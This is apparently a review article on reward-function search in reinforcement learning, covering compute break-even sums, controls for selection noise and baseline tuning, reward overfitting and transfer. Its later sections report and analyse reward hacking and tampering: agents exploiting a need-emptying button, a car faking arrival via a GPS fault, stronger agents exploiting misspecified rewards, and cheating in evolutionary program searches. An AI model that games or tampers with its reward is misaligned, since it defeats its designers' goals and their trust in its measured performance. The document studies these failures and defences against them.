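In the small grid with poor food at the end of every corridor and better food at the end of one, Bratman and colleagues first compared agents that all planned five steps ahead. Every agent with a critic did better than the ordinary one, but this showed only weak mitigation because the critics used extra time. They then compared agents at equal time per decision, over 20,000 steps that included the search itself. These are the limits below which the agent with a critic did better:

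| World | Main limitation of the planner | The search pays below |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid | Planning depth | About 0.22 milliseconds |
| Larger grid with pits | Number and length of simulated futures | About 8 milliseconds |
| Larger grid with dark rooms | The same, plus a model that can't represent the rooms | About 2 milliseconds |
| Taxi collecting a passenger | Number and length of simulated futures | About 4 milliseconds |

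With more time than this, it was better to plan further with the task reward.

The planners in the table were given their models. When agents had to learn a model of either larger grid, those with a critic did better at every time limit tested, partly because the chosen rewards encouraged exploration. In the taxi world, a critic that learned to pick a different reward in each situation did well, in effect giving the planner a series of nearby goals. A critic that looked for one reward to use throughout did badly because none of the 36 options was good enough alone. When the planner had to learn its model, even the critic that varied the reward did poorly, possibly because the planner's behaviour kept changing as its model changed.

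The largest test was the board game Othello. With the deepest planning, adding a critic nearly doubled the time per move. But at equal time per move, players with a critic, which planned less but with better rewards, scored higher than ordinary players against the same computer opponent.

The comparisons in these experiments include the search's computation but don't account for the information in the critic's features. In the small grid, those features included the distance to the better food. In Othello, the critic could assign a value to a piece on each of the 64 squares, while the ordinary player received a reward only when the game ended. Many of the ordinary player's simulated games stopped before that point and gave it no guidance. A stronger test would have given the ordinary player an estimate of how good each position was, learned from the same 64 features. The Othello result shows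 that learning a reward can be worth the time, but not that it is the best way to use those features.

### A break-even sum

A search may take too much computation to be worthwhile for one agent but still be worthwhile if many agents use the reward function it finds. Bratman and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, and it leads to a simple calculation.

Suppose a search takes N training runs, and each later agent that uses the searched reward saves a share s of one run while reaching the same performance. After M later agents, the total saving is Ms runs. The search breaks even when this equals N:

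M = N/s

The table gives the number of later agents needed for searches of three sizes, rounded up. The last row counts only one life for each of the 3,240 rewards in the original search, so it understates how much computation the search required.

| Training runs in the search | Each agent saves 10% of a run | Each saves 50% | Each saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 80 | 45 |
| 128 | 1,280 | 256 | 143 |
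| 3,240 | 32,400 | 6,480 | 3,600 |

The runs can differ in length. If agents take five hours to reach the required level with the task reward and one hour with the searched reward, each later agent saves four hours. A search of 128 one-hour runs then breaks even after 128/4 = 32 agents. If stopping poor candidates early cuts the search to 32 hours, it breaks even after eight. The search total should also include language-model fees, human checks and failed searches before the division.

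The meta-gradient search in Random ABC demonstrated the method but did not reduce the total experience needed. The search used the equivalent of more than 500,000 lifetimes. Even if the learned reward saved each later agent a full lifetime of experience, more than 500,000 agents would have to use it to offset the experience used in the search.

When the task reward fails almost completely, as with the robot hands' 1.4% success rate, there is no useful training time for a search to save. The realistic alternative is to have an expert write a reward, so the designer should compare the cost of the search with the cost of the expert's time and trial runs. One successful policy may then be enough to justify the whole search.

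M includes only agents that must each be trained separately. If a thousand identical robots will do the same job in the same conditions, the designer can train one policy and copy it to all of them, so a searched reward saves almost nothing on the other 999. Savings across many agents offset the resources used in the search when each agent needs its own training, for instance because their bodies or surroundings differ. But the more they differ from the agents used in the search, the less certain it is that the reward will suit them.

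## How can a real advantage be told from ordinary reward tuning?

Most people who train reinforcement learning agents already search for rewards informally, through *ordinary reward tuning*. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the reward, repeating this until one learning algorithm does well on one task. When Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

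A tuned reward can be very useful, but its higher score doesn't explain itself. Varied environments, short lives, changing worlds and limited agents are proposed causes of an advantage. A search that tries hundreds of rewards against one task reward will usually end with a higher score whether or not any of these causes is at work. Each rival explanation has a control that would expose it:

| Rival explanation | Control |
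|---|---|
| The reward contains the answer to one environment | Test it in held-out environments, which the search never used |
| The winner was lucky | Retrain agents with fresh random seeds, which change all the chance events |
| The task reward received less tuning | Allow equal effort for tuning learning rate, exploration and starting values |
| Potential-based shaping would have done as well | Search over shaping potentials too |
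| The reward had information that the other agent lacked | Give both agents the same inputs |
| Any search would have found it | Run a random search with the same number of training runs |
| The reward suits only one learner | Use it to train a different algorithm |

Luck is the only one of these explanations that would mean the measured gain isn't real. Under the others, the gain is real but, depending on the explanation, it holds only in some settings, could be achieved with less effort, or comes from something other than the reward search.

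### Environments the search never used

The Hungry-Thirsty domain has twelve placements of food and water, so a designer could search for a reward function using eight and test the best one on the other four. The held-out placements need to differ from the rest in ways that matter, as an experiment by Booth and colleagues illustrates. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to produce the best agent they could in a version of this domain with 200-step episodes. Each participant chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the animal fed as effectively as the best policy under the task reward.

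83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave −0.05 to an animal that was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 to one that was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 to one that was neither. An animal that stays beside the water collects 0.5 on most steps without ever eating, so a long walk to the food isn't worth it. A designer who tested only neighbouring corners would have missed this problem.

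This check is stricter than the optimal reward problem, which lets a reward change the best policy if that raises the agents' fitness. But many participants seem to have changed the best policy by accident. Most of them (83%) graded each situation by how good it seemed, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

Researchers can apply the same control to search methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two new recipes for language-model search, developed by changing one design choice at a time on four robot-arm tasks. The recipes still ranked first and second when the researchers excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development.

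### How much of the winning score is luck?

Suppose a search tests 120 candidates that are all equally good. It estimates each one's fitness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a few training runs, and these estimates have a standard error of 0.05. The highest of 120 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.57 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score can be expected to overstate its candidate's fitness by about

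2.57 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

If the task reward is just as good and the experimenter scores it only once, the search will seem to have found an improvement of 0.13 where there is none. This overstatement, called *selection noise* or the winner's curse, grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be 0.08 with 10 candidates, 0.18 with 3,240 and 0.21 with 54,000.

Luck matters less when candidates really differ. Suppose that their true fitness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that the measurement error is still 0.05. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.112, and the top one is about 0.29 above average. The share of that lead due to luck is

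0.05² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 20%

so the winner is really about 0.23 better than average, not 0.29. Running four times as many lives per candidate would halve the error. A cheaper solution is to retrain agents with only the winning reward, using fresh seeds, and to report only the new score. Three of the six finalists that Metoyer retrained in this way scored lower than before.

Booth and colleagues looked for rewards that worked much better with one algorithm than with another. One reward kept the animal fed for an average of 232,055 steps with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and for only 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. When they ran each algorithm 30 more times, the averages were about 138,900 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but it was little more than half the original, a drop they do not remark on.

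Some procedures select twice. Li and colleagues score each candidate reward function by the best policy that appears at any point during training, then pick the candidate with the best score. A brief lucky stretch in one run can therefore raise a candidate's score.

### Has the task reward had a fair chance?

If a search tries 120 rewards, equal effort for the task reward means trying it with 120 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and starting values. Singh and colleagues partly did this in their experiment with boxes of food. They tuned the learning and exploration rates for every reward and allowed task rewards with optimistic starting values. But their 54,000 candidates included far more rewards of other kinds, which therefore had more chances than the task rewards to score well by luck.

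A weak baseline can account for most of a gain. In Dubey and colleagues' world with moving food, switching to a better task reward produced 91% of the improvement.

The order of tuning matters too. Booth and colleagues point out that automated systems usually find a reward first and then adjust other choices, such as the size of the neural network, with that reward fixed. They suggest adjusting everything together, because the best reward depends on the other choices. Tuning order can also affect the baseline, because a learning rate the designer picked while using the searched reward may be wrong for the task reward.

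Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, compared shaping directly with less restricted rewards. They used a neural network that gives each state s a number Φ(s), and turned this number into a reward in four ways:

| Version | Reward for moving from s to s′ |
|---|---|
| Shaping added to the task reward | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
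| Shaping alone | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Free bonus added to the task reward | r + Φ(s′) |
| Free bonus alone | Φ(s′) |

Each version went through the same evolutionary search, which lasted 50 rounds. Each round trained agents with 16 slightly different networks and shifted the weights towards the networks that scored best. A network scored higher the fewer training steps its agents needed to solve the task, with a penalty if they fell short of solving it. The tasks were crossing a grid beside a cliff, balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car out of a valley and making a simulated robot run.

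Adding shaping to the task reward was fairly reliable, but often did no better than the task reward alone. A free bonus never failed completely and often did better than shaping. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the free bonus amounts to shaping without a discount, but that can't be quite right, because undiscounted shaping would still subtract the current state's potential, Φ(s). Without that subtraction, the bonus can change which policy is best, as it did for the simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

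The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that shaping would always have done as well, at least when the same search has to find the potential. It doesn't rule out that the reward encoded the solution, because each search used only one task and the network could have marked the safe route past that particular cliff.

Unequal information is harder to correct, because a searched reward is sometimes useful because of its memory. An experimenter can remove the extra information from the reward or give it to the competing agent. Zheng and colleagues did both. Their learned reward did much worse without its memory, and RL², a competing agent with its own memory and earlier experience, outperformed the learned reward in familiar conditions.

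A random search tests something else: whether the search method deserves the credit. If one candidate in 20 is good, the chance that 120 random draws miss all the good ones is

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002

In that case a sophisticated search adds little, and the credit belongs mainly to whoever chose the candidate set. On the tasks used for selection, Metoyer found no clear difference between the winners of a random search and a more elaborate one. Even so, the winning reward may still do much better than the task reward.

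### Does the reward suit only one learner?

Booth and colleagues call a combination of algorithm, settings and environment a *learning context*. In their definition, a reward r₁ is *overfit* to the contexts D₁ in which someone designed it if there is another reward r₂ for which

F(r₁, D₁) > F(r₂, D₁), but F(r₁, D) < F(r₂, D)

Here D is a wider set of contexts and F is average fitness. The reward r₁ does better than the alternative in the contexts the designer tested, but worse on average across D.

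The optimal reward problem is to find the best reward for one particular agent, so the reward doesn't need to suit other agents if the designer will only ever use that one. But testing it with other learners can help explain why it improves performance. A reward that reflects a fact about the environments, such as the need to drink before eating, should help many kinds of learner, while one that makes up for shallow planning should help only shallow planners. If a reward helps only at a learning rate of 0.25, it is probably making up for a setting the designer could have changed instead.

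To find out how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions in the Hungry-Thirsty domain. Each function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They ranked the functions by fitness over all of training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They also ranked 107 reward functions written by participants in their experiment, using four different algorithms.

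The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ near 0.

| What changed | τ | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
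| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C (both policy-gradient methods) | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46% to 49.5% |

Knowing which of two rewards was better in one context therefore barely helped predict which would be better in another. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score averaged only ten agents. Ranking the rewards twice in the same context would show how much of it is noise.

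Noise can't explain the most extreme cases. One reward function gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, Q-learning agents using it stayed fed for about 94,300 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 12,600 with 0.99. Starting values probably account for much of this difference. By Wiewiora's result, a reward of −1 on every step has the same effect as starting all table entries at 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 with the lower discount factor and 100 with the higher one. The effect of the higher starting values also fades 20 times more slowly, so the agents with the higher discount factor may have spent most of their lives exploring. If so, the designer could have fixed this by changing the starting values.

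The thirst penalty that won in 2009 had lost its advantage in these experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was a task reward that gave −0.05 to a hungry animal and 0.5 to a fed one, and ignored thirst. Among the 107 rewards, a task reward was also best for both PPO and A2C.

The reason may be that these agents trained for 400,000 or 1,000,000 steps, compared with 75,000 in the original experiment. A searched reward should matter less when agents have more time to learn. However, the new version also reset the animal every 200 steps. Singh and colleagues had also found a narrow peak at a thirst penalty of 0.04, which the search over 5,196 rewards could not include because its allowed values were at least 0.05 apart.

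In the experiment with human participants, Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements. They tested all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant had tried a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps, but submitted one that kept them fed for only 1,031.

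The researchers set aside the algorithms and settings that participants had submitted, so the 68% figure doesn't show that 15 people chose badly for their own agents. The threshold was also low. A lead of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with any one of the three algorithms was enough, which is an average of four extra fed steps per 200-step episode.

Overfitting also distorts comparisons between algorithms. Suppose researchers tune a reward for a new algorithm, then remove one component of the algorithm and see performance fall. The component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the complete version better. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that serves as a setting of the learner. The optimal reward problem is based on this same separation between evaluation and guidance.

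### Training new learners with an old reward

A reward may drop in the ranking and still be much better than the task reward. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether reward networks found with one algorithm would help another. They switched from Q-learning to SARSA on the cliff task, from DDQN to Dueling DDQN on the pole task, and from TD3 to PPO on the car and running robot tasks. They usually trained 100 agents for each comparison, ten with each of ten reward networks.

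The new algorithms still benefited when the reward network added either shaping or a free bonus to the task reward. They learned significantly faster in the cliff and pole tasks and moderately faster with the car, and the running robot reached a higher final score. The networks also worked when the experimenters varied settings such as the learning rate and discount factor.

On the cliff and pole tasks, however, training with some versions of the reward first improved the new learners and then made them worse. Ferreira and colleagues don't know why, and suggest stopping training early. That works only if someone keeps measuring performance on the real task, because the searched reward doesn't show the decline.

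These results are consistent with those of Booth and colleagues, because a reward can help every learner even if each learner does best with a different reward. Some of the new learners were also very similar to the old ones. SARSA differs from Q-learning mainly in updating towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, and Dueling DDQN mainly changes the structure of the neural network. The change from TD3 to PPO is a stronger test. So is the one by Zheng and colleagues, in which a reward that came from policy-gradient agents also helped Q-learning agents.

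A designer who wants a reward that works for many learners can vary the learner during the search. Ferreira and colleagues tried this with *synthetic environments*, in which a neural network generates the whole environment, including the reward. When the search used agents with fixed settings, agents with other settings learned poorly in the resulting environments. When the search varied the settings, agents needed an average of 6,818 steps to learn to balance the pole, compared with 16,887 in the real environment. Varying the settings did not improve reward networks, which already seemed less prone to overfitting.

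### Changing the condition itself

Even if a reward passes all these tests, its advantage may still be unexplained. The most informative test is to vary the condition thought to explain the advantage and see whether the advantage changes with it. At each level of the condition, the experimenter repeats the search, tunes the task reward equally, and compares the best reward from the search with the best tuned task reward on fresh seeds.

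| Proposed condition | What to vary | What should happen to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short lives | The number of steps in a life | It becomes a smaller share of the total as lives get longer |
| Many environments | The number of environments in the search | It grows in held-out environments |
| Changing environments | Whether, and how often, the food moves | It appears or grows when change begins |
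| Limited agents | Planning depth, memory or the agent's model | It vanishes when the limit is gone |

An under-tuned baseline has no particular reason to produce these patterns. The most severely limited agents may again be exceptions.

Variety needs a more careful prediction than the other conditions. A shared reward can't beat separate ones in the environments used for the search, so any advantage would have to appear in new environments. In the more fragile of Jain and colleagues' driving scenarios, the searched cost became reliable from new starting positions only when the search had used enough different starting positions, which fits the prediction.

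Dubey and colleagues' figures fit the prediction for changing environments. Adding the expectation term to the best task reward slightly lowered the total when the food stayed in place, but raised it when the food moved. However, lives were also twice as long when the food moved, so the movement wasn't the only difference.

Selection noise can make the gain from searching over rewards appear to grow as lives get shorter, which is also the pattern expected of a real advantage. If chance events are roughly independent from step to step, cutting lives to a quarter of their length doubles the standard error of an agent's average fitness per step. In the example with 120 equally good candidates, the winner's apparent lead would then rise from 0.13 to 0.26. Evaluating the selected reward on fresh seeds removes this false trend.

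Another check is to test each winning reward at the other lifetimes. If lifetime matters, each reward should do best at the lifetime it was selected for. The rewards in Sorg's worms and fish example would probably pass, because the penalty for eating fish, which suited medium-length lives, would be a serious handicap in long ones. If one reward won at every length, the search would have found a useful reward, but its advantage would not depend on lifetime.

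The main studies differ in which explanations they can exclude:

| Study | Controls included | Main explanation left open | Was the condition varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, boxes of food | Learning and exploration rates tuned for every reward | Luck, or a shaping reward | Partly: food appeared late, but lives were also longer |
| Sorg, worms and fish | Best constant added to the task reward | A more informative shaping reward | Yes: lifetime |
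| Sorg and colleagues, visible worm | A separate search at each planning depth | The reward's record of recent actions | Yes: the gain vanished with deep planning |
| Bratman and colleagues | Equal computing time per decision | Information in the candidate rewards | Yes: computing time |
| Zheng and colleagues | New lifetimes, another learner, policy transfer | Extra memory and earlier experience | No |
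| Dubey and colleagues | Settings tuned for every reward | A different discount factor | Partly: food stayed or moved, but lives also differed |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Shaping, changed settings, another learner | An answer to the one task used | No |
| Li and colleagues | Equal numbers of candidates | Luck, or a fit to one learner | No |
| Metoyer | Fresh seeds, a held-out task, random search | A better-tuned agent with the task reward | No |

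## Does a searched reward still work when the agent or its surroundings change?

An agent trained on a searched reward pursues that reward, not the designer's measure of success. The search tested whether pursuing the reward also led to success by that measure, but only for the agents and environments it tried. For the animal on the grid, the best reward penalised thirst because a thirsty animal could not eat. If someone moved the animal to a world where it could eat while thirsty, the penalty would still send it to the water, and it would miss meals on each trip. The task reward would not need to change, because a meal counts the same in both worlds.

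A searched reward includes a guess about how this agent can best reach the goal. That guess can become wrong when the task changes, the agent gains a new action, or the designer improves the agent.

### Transfer to a new task

Metoyer tested a searched reward on a new task and a new action. The candidate rewards were modelled on bodily needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a theory in which an animal's *drive* measures how far its body is from its ideal state, and a reward is a fall in drive. Eating is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal but not to a full one.

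Metoyer's agents had four needs, one for each of four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling (opening or closing a door, or opening a box). Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It grows at a fixed refill rate and falls by a fixed amount, its relief, when the event happens. The total drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and the reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it. Each need has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, which makes twelve numbers to search over.

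The search used two small grid-world tasks. In one, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the other, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES generated 120 candidate rewards, and a random search generated another 120. Metoyer trained three agents per candidate on each task, then ten more per task for each of six finalists, for a total of 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each. The agents used PPO and learned from the searched reward plus the task reward. Each run's score was its *learning-curve area*, the average success rate over all of training, from 0 to 1. Metoyer published the protocol, including the final tests, before the first search run, so the results could not influence the choice of tests.

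All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on fresh seeds, with the leader falling from 0.707 to 0.587, while all three random-search finalists scored higher. The drops look like selection noise, but that doesn't explain the gains. Metoyer suggests that differences between the sets of seeds may have contributed.

The CMA-ES finalist that did best on the fresh seeds went on to the final tests. Three of its needs never refill, so it rewards a pickup, a drop and a toggle only once each per episode. Its need for new views refills slowly.

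| Event | Weight | Payment the first time |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.10 |

The held-out task has several closed doors. The agent must open the side room that contains the key, then unlock the door in front of its target. Metoyer trained 20 new agents with each reward on each task:

| Reward added to the task reward | Key and door | Box | Held-out task | Agents that mastered the held-out task |
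|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Searched, CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Searched, random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward did far better on the held-out task than the task reward alone and passed all three comparisons that Metoyer had registered for that task. But few of its agents mastered the task, whereas all the agents with the hand-designed reward did. On this task, the hand-designed reward gave credit for picking up only a key and opening only the locked door. The searched reward gave credit for the first toggle of any kind, so an agent could use up that credit on an irrelevant door. Metoyer suggests that this explains the gap, but the explanation is untested, and the rewards also differed in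 that the hand-designed reward's need for opening the door refilled. On the box task, where the hand-designed reward responded to general events, it did much worse than the searched one.

Metoyer notes that the evidence for transfer comes from one held-out task, one learner with one set of settings, and small grid worlds. The held-out task also resembled the two earlier ones, since all three involve a key and a locked door.

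### A button that empties the needs

These grid worlds have an action called "done" that normally does nothing. In a further test, Metoyer made it set all four needs to zero, an effect it did not have during the search. Taking the action then gives the agent the whole drive as reward, which is 0.64 at the start of an episode, without any progress on the task.

Metoyer trained 20 agents on the key-and-door task with the button and 20 without it. With the button, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that mastered the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with only the task reward had scored 0.286. Those agents used different seeds, but the comparison suggests that the searched reward was worse than the task reward alone once the button existed.

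Pressing the button gave less reward than solving the task quickly. The button's rewards telescope, as shaping rewards do, so their total for an episode is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. With these weights, that total cannot exceed 0.64, however often the agent presses, while reaching the goal quickly gives nearly 1. Ignoring discounting, an agent that pressed once and then solved the task would collect about 1.6.

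The added reward is close to potential-based shaping with −V as the potential. It lacks the discount factor, and the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't hold exactly. Even if it did, an agent might not learn that policy.

An earlier experiment supports the view that this was a failure of learning. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave PPO agents the hand-designed reward, which has three needs and a maximum total of 0.75. On the key-and-door task, 71 of 80 agents succeeded without a button and 2 of 80 with one. On an easier version of the corridor task, the button reduced successes from 20 of 20 to none. Metoyer also checked 200 layouts of the key-and-door task. In every layout, an agent with the button could get a discounted return of at least 1.46 by solving the task, but no more than 0.75 without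 solving it. The trained agents got about 0.7.

Metoyer's explanation, also untested, is that the button rewards random behaviour. An agent choosing randomly among its seven actions presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the available 0.75. Only the goal offers much more reward, and a random agent seldom reaches it. The button's frequent rewards may also obscure the rare reward for the goal when the learner updates its policy. The agents' behaviour fits this account, because their choices remained close to random. In the later study, they pressed the button on 7.9% of steps near the end of training, compared with 14.3% for a random policy.

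*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related problem, in which the agent tampers with the input to its reward function but leaves the function itself alone. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver, use it to appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The paper also analyzes when an agent has an incentive to tamper. Metoyer's agents had very little incentive. In a simplified version of the key-and-door task, the best use of the button was worth at most 0.048 more than ignoring it. Removing the incentive may therefore not be enough to protect an ordinary learner.

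### Changes that did less damage

Other searched rewards have survived changes to the agent, including the one from Zheng and colleagues that still helped agents with reversed controls.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports another searched reward that transferred, in this case to new environments and other learning algorithms. In this kind of learning, a network is trained to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward when the two are hard to distinguish. The researchers used a language model to evolve the formula that converts the network's output into a reward. The formula probably transferred partly because the network supplies the facts about each task, so the formula doesn't have to contain them.

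Searches over whole learning programs have had mixed results. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), one evolved program did well on six of eight tasks and another on only two. A comparison of the two suggested that simple fixed transformations transfer better than running statistics, and that hard-coded constants may not suit tasks with rewards of a different size. *GIFT* (2026), which concerns robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a reward stored in a large network may assign arbitrary values to situations unlike those in its training.

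Changing one setting of the learner can change how two rewards compare. PPO often rescales its advantage estimates within each batch of experience. In his earlier study, Metoyer tried a version of the hand-designed reward whose needs refilled quickly, with no button. With rescaling, 11 of 20 agents solved the key-and-door task and the other 9 kept picking up the key and dropping it. Without rescaling, all 20 solved it. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with rescaling and none without, so the two rewards tied only when rescaling was on.

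### Would the reward mislead a stronger agent?

Suppose a designer searches for a reward that suits a weak agent, then improves the agent's planning or memory and keeps the reward. The argument that this could backfire has four steps:

1. The best reward depends on the agent's limits.
2. A reward that makes up for a limit may favour the wrong behaviour once the limit is gone.
3. A stronger agent comes closer to whatever behaviour its reward favours.
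4. The designer doesn't replace the reward in time.

There is good evidence, including Sorg and colleagues' experiments with planners of different depths, that the best reward depends on the agent's limits. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the best reward can also change while a single agent is learning. They saved a simulated robot arm's policy at several points in training, trained copies of it briefly with different rewards, and compared the copies on the task. Comparisons from early in training were unstable or favoured a reward with frequent feedback, while later ones consistently favoured another reward. Policies that started with the frequent-feedback reward and soon switched to one closer to the task had an average final success rate of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for policies that used the closer reward throughout. These averages are over eight runs, which varied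 widely.

Whether a reward favours the wrong behaviour once the limit is gone depends on the reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that a reward can lead to very bad behaviour if it values a means as well as an end. Their example amounts to a job with three stages. Waiting is worth 0, preparing is worth −1, and finishing is worth a large number, say 100. After finishing, the agent has to wait again, for 100 steps on average. An agent that always moves on gets 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose its reward instead gives 5 for preparing, perhaps to encourage beginners. Moving on then earns 105/102, or 1.03 per step, while preparing forever earns 5 per step. The best policy for this reward never finishes the job, and by the designer's measure it scores −1 per step, the worst possible result. A search would reject this reward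 if its agents learned to prepare forever, but might accept it if they were too limited to learn that.

The reward that won Metoyer's search is much safer. Its largest value is for dropping something, which the key-and-door task doesn't require, but the agent can receive it only once. A perfect agent would waste a step or two on dropping the key and then reach the goal. The searched reward for the hidden-worm task looks riskier, because it gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. An agent that ate at the best possible rate would get only 0.017 per step from eating, while novelty can add almost 0.989 per step. An agent with a perfect memory might therefore give up meals for novelty, but Sorg and colleagues tested such an agent only with the task reward.

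Stronger agents sometimes exploit a faulty reward more fully. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on while doing worse by the true measure. In some cases performance fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. But the experimenters built these faults in by hand. A search discards candidates whose faults already hurt the agents used to test them, so searched rewards may have fewer faults, or faults that are harder to notice.

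*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why tests on weak agents can miss such faults. It calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of possible policies in opposite orders, so whether they are hackable depends on which policies are possible. In one of its examples, a person wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. If the robot can clean just one room, the two measures never rank a pair of options in opposite orders. If it can clean two, the person would rather have the bedroom and kitchen cleaned than the attic alone, but the robot's reward is higher for the attic alone.

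Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is possible, including those that act partly at random, two rewards avoid this conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A searched reward is therefore hackable if it ranks policies differently from the task reward and neither reward gives every policy the same value. An agent may still not find a policy that exploits the difference, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict.

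In the last step, the designer keeps the old reward, which is consistent with Booth and colleagues' observation that designers tend to settle on a reward before adjusting the rest of the agent.

None of these studies tests the whole argument. A direct test would take the reward found for a planner that looks three steps ahead, give it to one that looks eight steps ahead, and compare that planner's performance with its performance under the task reward, which is already optimal at that depth. So far, there is good evidence only that how well a searched reward works depends on the agent's limits. It is still a conjecture that a stronger agent would do worse with a reward found for a weaker one than with the task reward. Metoyer's button isn't an example, because those agents failed through weak learning. A better learner would have pressed the button once or twice and gone on to the goal.

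### What could protect against these failures?

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits and more varied tasks in the search. A search with the button present might have found a safer reward. Weights can be negative, and if they sum to less than zero, pressing the button at the start of an episode reduces the agent's reward. It is unknown whether such a reward would help as much with the task. Testing every candidate both with and without the button would also double the 1,440 runs in the main search.

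This protects only against exploits that someone has thought of. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model evolves programs to score well on a user-defined measure. Before a search began, a checking step warned users about known ways to cheat the measure. It caught many common problems, but new forms of cheating still appeared often during searches.

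A known exploit can also be made expensive. In the earlier study, Metoyer charged agents for each press of the button:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had wrongly predicted that agents would still fail with a penalty of 0.1, so the right penalty was hard to guess even in a simple world. With that penalty, agents learned more slowly than agents without a button.

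Another approach is to make the reward harder to tamper with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses rewards based on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. In Metoyer's worlds, the needs could be recalculated at each step from a record of pickups, drops, toggles and views, so resetting a stored number would have no effect. This would not help if the agent's observations were false, unless the earlier record showed that they were.

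Keeping the task reward as part of the total is simpler. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) did this in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adding their learned reward to the task reward. Solving the task remains the best policy if the added reward has a low enough ceiling, but may not if it has none. When Metoyer gave a constant bonus for every event, all 20 agents in one test exploited it, with about 297 pickups per episode and a total bonus of about 77, whereas the task reward was at most 1. But a ceiling doesn't ensure that the agent learns. Most of the agents with the button failed even though their added reward had a ceiling and they also received the task reward.

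The designer can also search again whenever the agent changes. This is cheap in small worlds, where the computing for Metoyer's 1,560 runs cost about $22. For larger agents, brief trials on copies of the current agent, like those of Wu and colleagues, would take less computing than a full search. But those trials were unreliable while the agent was still weak, and no fixed schedule for switching rewards worked best with every set of candidate rewards. A sudden switch can also disrupt learning, because the agent's value estimates still reflect the old reward.

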